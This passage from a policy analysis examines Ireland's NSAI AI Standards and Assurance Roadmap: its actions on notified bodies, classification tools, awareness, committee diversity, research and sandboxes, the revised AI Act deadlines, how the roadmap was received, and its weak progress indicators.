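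If NSAI did apply, the enterprise minister, to whom NSAI answers, would make the decision for many products. The Act requires notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies they assess, so the Department would have to show that it treated NSAI as strictly as it would a private competitor. Leaving the assessment to the national accreditation body, which the Act allows, would be one way to avoid this problem.

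NSAI could still help the regulators. The Act requires competent authorities to have staff who know the existing standards, and NSAI is the obvious place in Ireland to find that knowledge. But the Bill's cooperation forum is for the competent authorities, so NSAI may need an invitation to take part.

### Action 10: a tool for classifying AI systems

NSAI gave this task to a "national supervisory authority", a term that appeared in the 2021 proposal but that EU lawmakers later dropped. The AI Office is the closest equivalent, but it began work only in August 2026, and the functions that Lynch and Davis describe do not include building such a tool. The minister can add functions by order, and the Office could probably treat the tool as part of its duty to raise awareness of the Act. It is unclear whether work on one has begun.

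Companies would benefit from such a tool. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, but Article 6 makes an exception for systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, so a program that puts CVs into a common format may be exempt from the high-risk rules. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a program that ranks applicants remains high-risk. The Commission has to issue guidelines with practical examples of such cases. An Irish tool would have to follow them, so there was some reason to wait for the guidelines.

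### New dates for the high-risk rules

The 2026 amendments extended the deadlines for everyone. Lynch and Davis list the new dates, using the text that the European Parliament approved in June. The amendments became law in July.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Naming of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
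| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the amendments already apply. A ban on apps that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (Irish Legal News, *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*).

NSAI tied its deadlines for the notified body, the certification guide and the classification tool to the date the Act would apply. When that date moved, the deadlines moved with it, so none of the three is late yet. The deadline for naming authorities did not move, because the Act set a separate date for it.

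The extra time is shorter than it appears because a provider that needs a notified body's certificate by December 2027 will have to apply well before then, and NSAI would need its own designation even earlier.

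## What did it offer small firms, researchers and workers, and how was it received?

NSAI's roadmap offered small firms and researchers information about AI standards and a chance to help write them, but no money. It offered workers very little. The companion paper has more practical ideas on guidance, training and test environments, but few of them were included in the roadmap's ten actions. The public response was polite and brief, and most of it came from the government that had asked for the roadmap.

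### Firm and soft promises

Four of the ten actions deal with who knows about AI standards and who takes part in writing them. NSAI worded some of these promises much more firmly than others.

| Action | What NSAI undertook to do | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Develop and roll out" an awareness campaign; "continue to expand" a catalogue of use cases | Sales of AI standards in Ireland; publication of the catalogue; share of registered high-risk systems assessed by an Irish notified body |
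| 6 | Keep small firms and others informed; build a more diverse mirror committee | "Diverse and inclusive expert membership" |
| 8 | "Investigate" funding, such as travel costs, for independent experts and people from small organisations, civil society and research | Number of such people representing Ireland in working groups |
| 9 | Promote standards to researchers; raise the share of research proposals that include standards work; "explore" ways to give such research priority | Proposals involving AI standards, by value and as a share of all proposals |

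Action 8 committed NSAI only to an investigation, so NSAI could complete it without paying for any trips. Under Action 9, NSAI did want the share of proposals to rise, but it does not award research grants and undertook only to "explore" the question of priority with the bodies that do.

### The awareness campaign

As part of the campaign, NSAI held a two-hour webinar on the coming AI Act with Danish Standards, CEN and CENELEC on 24 November 2023, four months after the launch. The speakers came from the Commission, national standards bodies and companies, including Ireland's SoapBox Labs. In the announcement, NSAI also invited businesses, state agencies, charities and universities to join its AI committee or comment on draft standards through its website.

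NSAI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* lists the campaign first among that year's main actions under the roadmap. It calls the events "well-attended" but gives no attendance figures, so it is hard to tell how many small Irish firms the campaign reached.

It was needed. *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's update of the 2021 strategy, stated that developers and deployers of AI "will be required to comply with these standards" under the Act. That is wrong, because a company that doesn't follow a harmonised standard loses only the presumption of conformity and can still show in other ways that it meets the law. A small firm that believed the Department might buy standards it had no duty to follow.

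The same document has a more useful message for most small firms: the Act places few or no obligations on businesses that use AI for tasks such as transcription, marketing or stock control. It also includes a plan for another campaign on the AI Act and standards, for small firms and multinationals. The Department assigned the campaign to itself, Enterprise Ireland and IDA, and did not name NSAI, which was already running one on the same subject.

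The catalogue of use cases is harder to trace. The phrase "continue to expand" implies that one already existed in 2023, yet the indicator is its publication. NSAI did not include it in its list of 2024 actions. An international collection of AI use cases had been available since 2021, but NSAI wanted examples of what standards add when a company adopts AI, which are more persuasive to a sceptical business owner.

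NSAI has done this in other fields. Its 2024 annual report quotes the head of a Sligo engineering company, who says that certification for medical device work helped the company win customers in Ireland and abroad. A few similar accounts from companies using AI standards would do much to meet this part of Action 2.

### Who gets a seat on the committee

With Action 6, NSAI wanted to bring more small firms, start-ups, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public onto the mirror committee.

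The committee grew from 41 members in 2022 to 46 in 2024, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2022* and *Annual Report 2024* on its information technology committees. *Annual Report 2025* also gives 46, but NSAI may have reused the previous year's table. Every other committee in the 2025 table also has the same number of members as the year before, even though NSAI wrote that it had added new experts.

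None of these reports breaks down the committee's membership by type of employer, such as multinationals or start-ups, so readers can't tell from them whether the committee has become more diverse.

The best evidence of progress is a sentence in NSAI's main annual report for 2024. NSAI wrote that it had brought small firms into its delegation through the national committees, and that Ireland sent its largest delegation yet to JTC 21's plenary in November 2024. It didn't give the delegation's size, name the firms, or mention ethicists, lawyers or the public, whom Action 6 also covers.

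The time and expense of taking part are an obstacle for these groups. NSAI reports that its subcommittees generally meet at least twice a year and that experts may also attend project meetings, usually every month. A multinational can make this part of someone's job, but the founder of a small recruitment software company would have to give up days of paid work and would probably see little return until the standard came out. Travel funding would help, but it wouldn't pay for the lost working time.

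Action 8 therefore matters more than its cautious wording suggests. The list of 2024 actions does not include a travel fund. For 2026, NSAI planned to engage with stakeholders "to provide support for SME participation in key areas of standardisation". It did not say whether the support would include money or whether the key areas would include AI, and the plan does not mention the civil society groups and independent experts named in Action 8. Small firms have a stronger claim to help than in 2023, because Article 62 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires member states to make it easier for such firms to take part in standardisation.

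### Standards in research

Under Action 9, NSAI planned to work with Science Foundation Ireland, then the main state funder of science and engineering research, to get standards work into more research proposals. It planned this because researchers often know about a technology's weaknesses before a standards committee does, and their findings can reach commercial products through a standard.

NSAI has continued to promote standards work. In April 2024 it presented a European code of practice on linking research with standards at an event run by Knowledge Transfer Ireland, which helps businesses use publicly funded research. It also gives an annual award to people and organisations that build standards work into their research or product development. One of the two winners in 2024 came from University College Dublin. NSAI says its European work also helps it find and promote funding for researchers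 who want to help develop standards.

There is less evidence that the state has changed how it funds research. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment included five actions on AI research in the 2024 strategy update, but none of them mentions standards. NSAI had chosen the share of proposals that involve AI standards as its indicator, but its 2024 report gives no figure for this. Only the research funders could supply one, and they would first have to start recording which proposals include such work.

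### What the companion paper wanted for small firms

The Top Team's members said much more about small firms than the ten actions reflect. They thought small firms would need "comprehensive freely available guidance" and practical tools to cope with the AI Act. NSAI recorded that these should cover topics including which systems fall under the Act, who is responsible for what, how to classify a system by risk and how to deal with bias.

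Parts of this remain in the roadmap as the guides in Actions 1 and 4 and the classification tool in Action 10. But none of these actions includes the word "freely", and the standards cost money.

Much of the companion paper's advice concerns CeADAR, a state-backed centre for applied AI at University College Dublin, which had two people on the Top Team. CeADAR is Ireland's hub for AI in a European network of centres that help companies and public bodies adopt digital technology. The members wanted it to have the resources to:

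- provide tools, training and guidance on AI and its regulation, and direct companies to legal advice;
- assess how ready a company is to use AI;
- help small firms turn a working prototype into a product they can sell at scale;
- act as a dedicated channel for small firms with questions about the Act.

CeADAR offers much of this. *AI – Here for Good*, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's August 2023 progress report on the national strategy, put CeADAR's funding as a hub at €1.9 million a year. By October 2024, its free or low-cost services for small firms included a digital maturity assessment with follow-up advice, workshops for planning a trial project, and courses such as "AI Essentials for Everyone". It was also starting a nine-month mentoring programme for 12 companies.

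However, most of the services that the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment described are about using AI, and the Top Team had also wanted help with the rules. The 2023 progress report suggested that the two could be combined by having CeADAR help businesses judge whether an AI product is trustworthy, with certification developed under the roadmap playing "an important role". The 2024 update promised to "examine options" for expanding CeADAR into a national centre for all businesses, a commitment about as weak as NSAI's promise to investigate travel funding.

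Businesses with up to 50 employees can also apply for a Grow Digital voucher of up to €5,000 towards digital systems, including AI. The Department's examples of eligible spending do not include buying standards or paying for certification.

### The sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a company learns what the regulator expects before putting a new AI system on the market, and the regulator learns how the technology works. The Top Team wanted start-ups, small firms, multinationals and public bodies to have fair access to sandboxes. It also saw value in adding AI to sandboxes in fields such as financial technology, and thought Ireland could learn from a pilot in Spain.

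In August 2023 the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment reported that NSAI was watching the pilot and that Ireland was still investigating whether to have a sandbox. The 2024 strategy update made setting one up a formal action, and the new AI Office has since become responsible for running it.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives small firms based in the EU priority access to sandboxes if they meet the conditions, and lets them take part free of charge apart from exceptional costs. This goes further than "fair access", which could mean only that every applicant is treated alike. A sandbox place could be worth more to the recruitment software company than anything in Actions 2, 6 or 8, since it would get advice on its own product.

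### Skills and workers

NSAI recorded the Top Team's support for "hybrid skills" that combine knowledge of AI with standards, ethics, law and regulation. This was good advice, because someone checking recruitment software against the AI Act has to understand both how a model can discriminate and what counts as discrimination in law, and few degrees teach both.

The ten actions reduce this to one line of Action 7, which calls for "initiatives to build expertise in AI regulation, conformity assessment and standards development". The stated purpose is to improve Ireland's international reputation. The line doesn't mention courses, numbers of people or a budget. NSAI has been developing a programme for young professionals in standardisation, which could help, although it covers all fields.

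The roadmap offers even less to workers whose employers use AI on them. None of its actions deals with AI used to hire, schedule or monitor them, and Action 6 does not name trade unions among the groups NSAI wanted on its committee. The European Trade Union Confederation follows JTC 21's work closely, so unions have an interest in these standards.

In the companion paper, NSAI expected AI to create jobs and raise incomes. It also cited official 2021 figures showing that only one in 12 Irish enterprises used AI, so most workplaces would not be affected for some time. By October 2024 the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment was more cautious. It cited studies indicating that AI was likely to affect about a third of employment in Ireland, and warned that workers would need new skills if AI was to complement their jobs. The roadmap had no separate action on skills.

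### Reception

At the roadmap's launch, Minister Richmond predicted that it would play a major part in making Ireland a world leader in AI, and Minister Calleary called it "an important milestone" (Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, *Ministers Richmond and Calleary launch Ireland’s AI Standards and Assurance Roadmap*).

The Irish Times covered the launch in a short news report by Gleeson, *Roadmap for 'safe and ethical' use of AI is published by Government*, which quoted only NSAI's chief executive and kept close to the official announcement. The Department had said that audits, certification and impact assessments "can" all form part of an assurance system. The newspaper wrote that they "will", a small change that made the plan sound more settled than it was.

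Three weeks later, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment marked the strategy's action on the roadmap as "Complete". This was accurate, because the action was only to publish a roadmap, but the government was already counting it as an achievement when work on its ten actions had barely begun. Advertiser.ie's *Calleary issues call-out for AI Advisory members* and the law firm Fieldfisher's *Progress report on implementation of the National AI Strategy* both included the roadmap in their lists of achievements, while RTÉ's *Government to establish artificial intelligence advisory council* left it out. The minister gave parliament a similar list that November (Oireachtas, 2023).

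The 2024 strategy update partly corrected this by adding an action to implement the roadmap, though it set no deadline. The Department shares responsibility for the action with NSAI and two newly involved agencies, Enterprise Ireland and IDA, which have far more contact with businesses than NSAI does.

Independent criticism seems to be scarce. eolas Magazine's *AI strategy* argued that new rules and guidance would probably force an overhaul of the national strategy, but that comment was about the strategy as a whole. None of the press and law firm coverage described here examines the ten actions or their cost. One likely reason is that many of the people in Ireland best placed to criticise the roadmap had helped to prepare it. The AI Act was also still under negotiation, and it mattered much more to anyone worried about AI regulation.

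### Could anyone tell whether it worked?

None of the ten indicators has a baseline or a numerical target. Publishing a document or tool is enough to meet four of them and part of a fifth, whether or not anyone uses it.

The weakest indicator is probably the volume of AI standards sold in Ireland, which partly measures NSAI's own income. The AI Act will push companies to buy EN 18286 whether or not NSAI runs a campaign, and some buyers will never read it. A small firm that gets good free advice from CeADAR but buys no standards would not count.

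According to NSAI's 2024 report, customers viewed or downloaded standards of all kinds 286,209 times through its online subscription service, 11% more than in 2023. The report does not give a figure for AI standards. The five bestsellers in 2024 covered electrical wiring, emergency lighting, domestic gas, fire alarms and fire extinguishers.

The indicator for Action 8 is much better. It is the number of people from small firms, research and civil society who represent Ireland in working groups, and NSAI should be able to count them from its own records of accredited experts. Figures for 2023 and each year since would show whether participation had widened.

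NSAI's 2024 report does not assess progress on each of the roadmap's ten actions or use their indicators. The closest it comes is a list of three actions: the awareness campaign, the Dublin event with ADAPT and the broader delegation. NSAI could easily fill part of this gap by publishing the employers of the mirror committee's 46 members, as it did for the 53 people on the Top Team. That would show how far it has got with Action 6.
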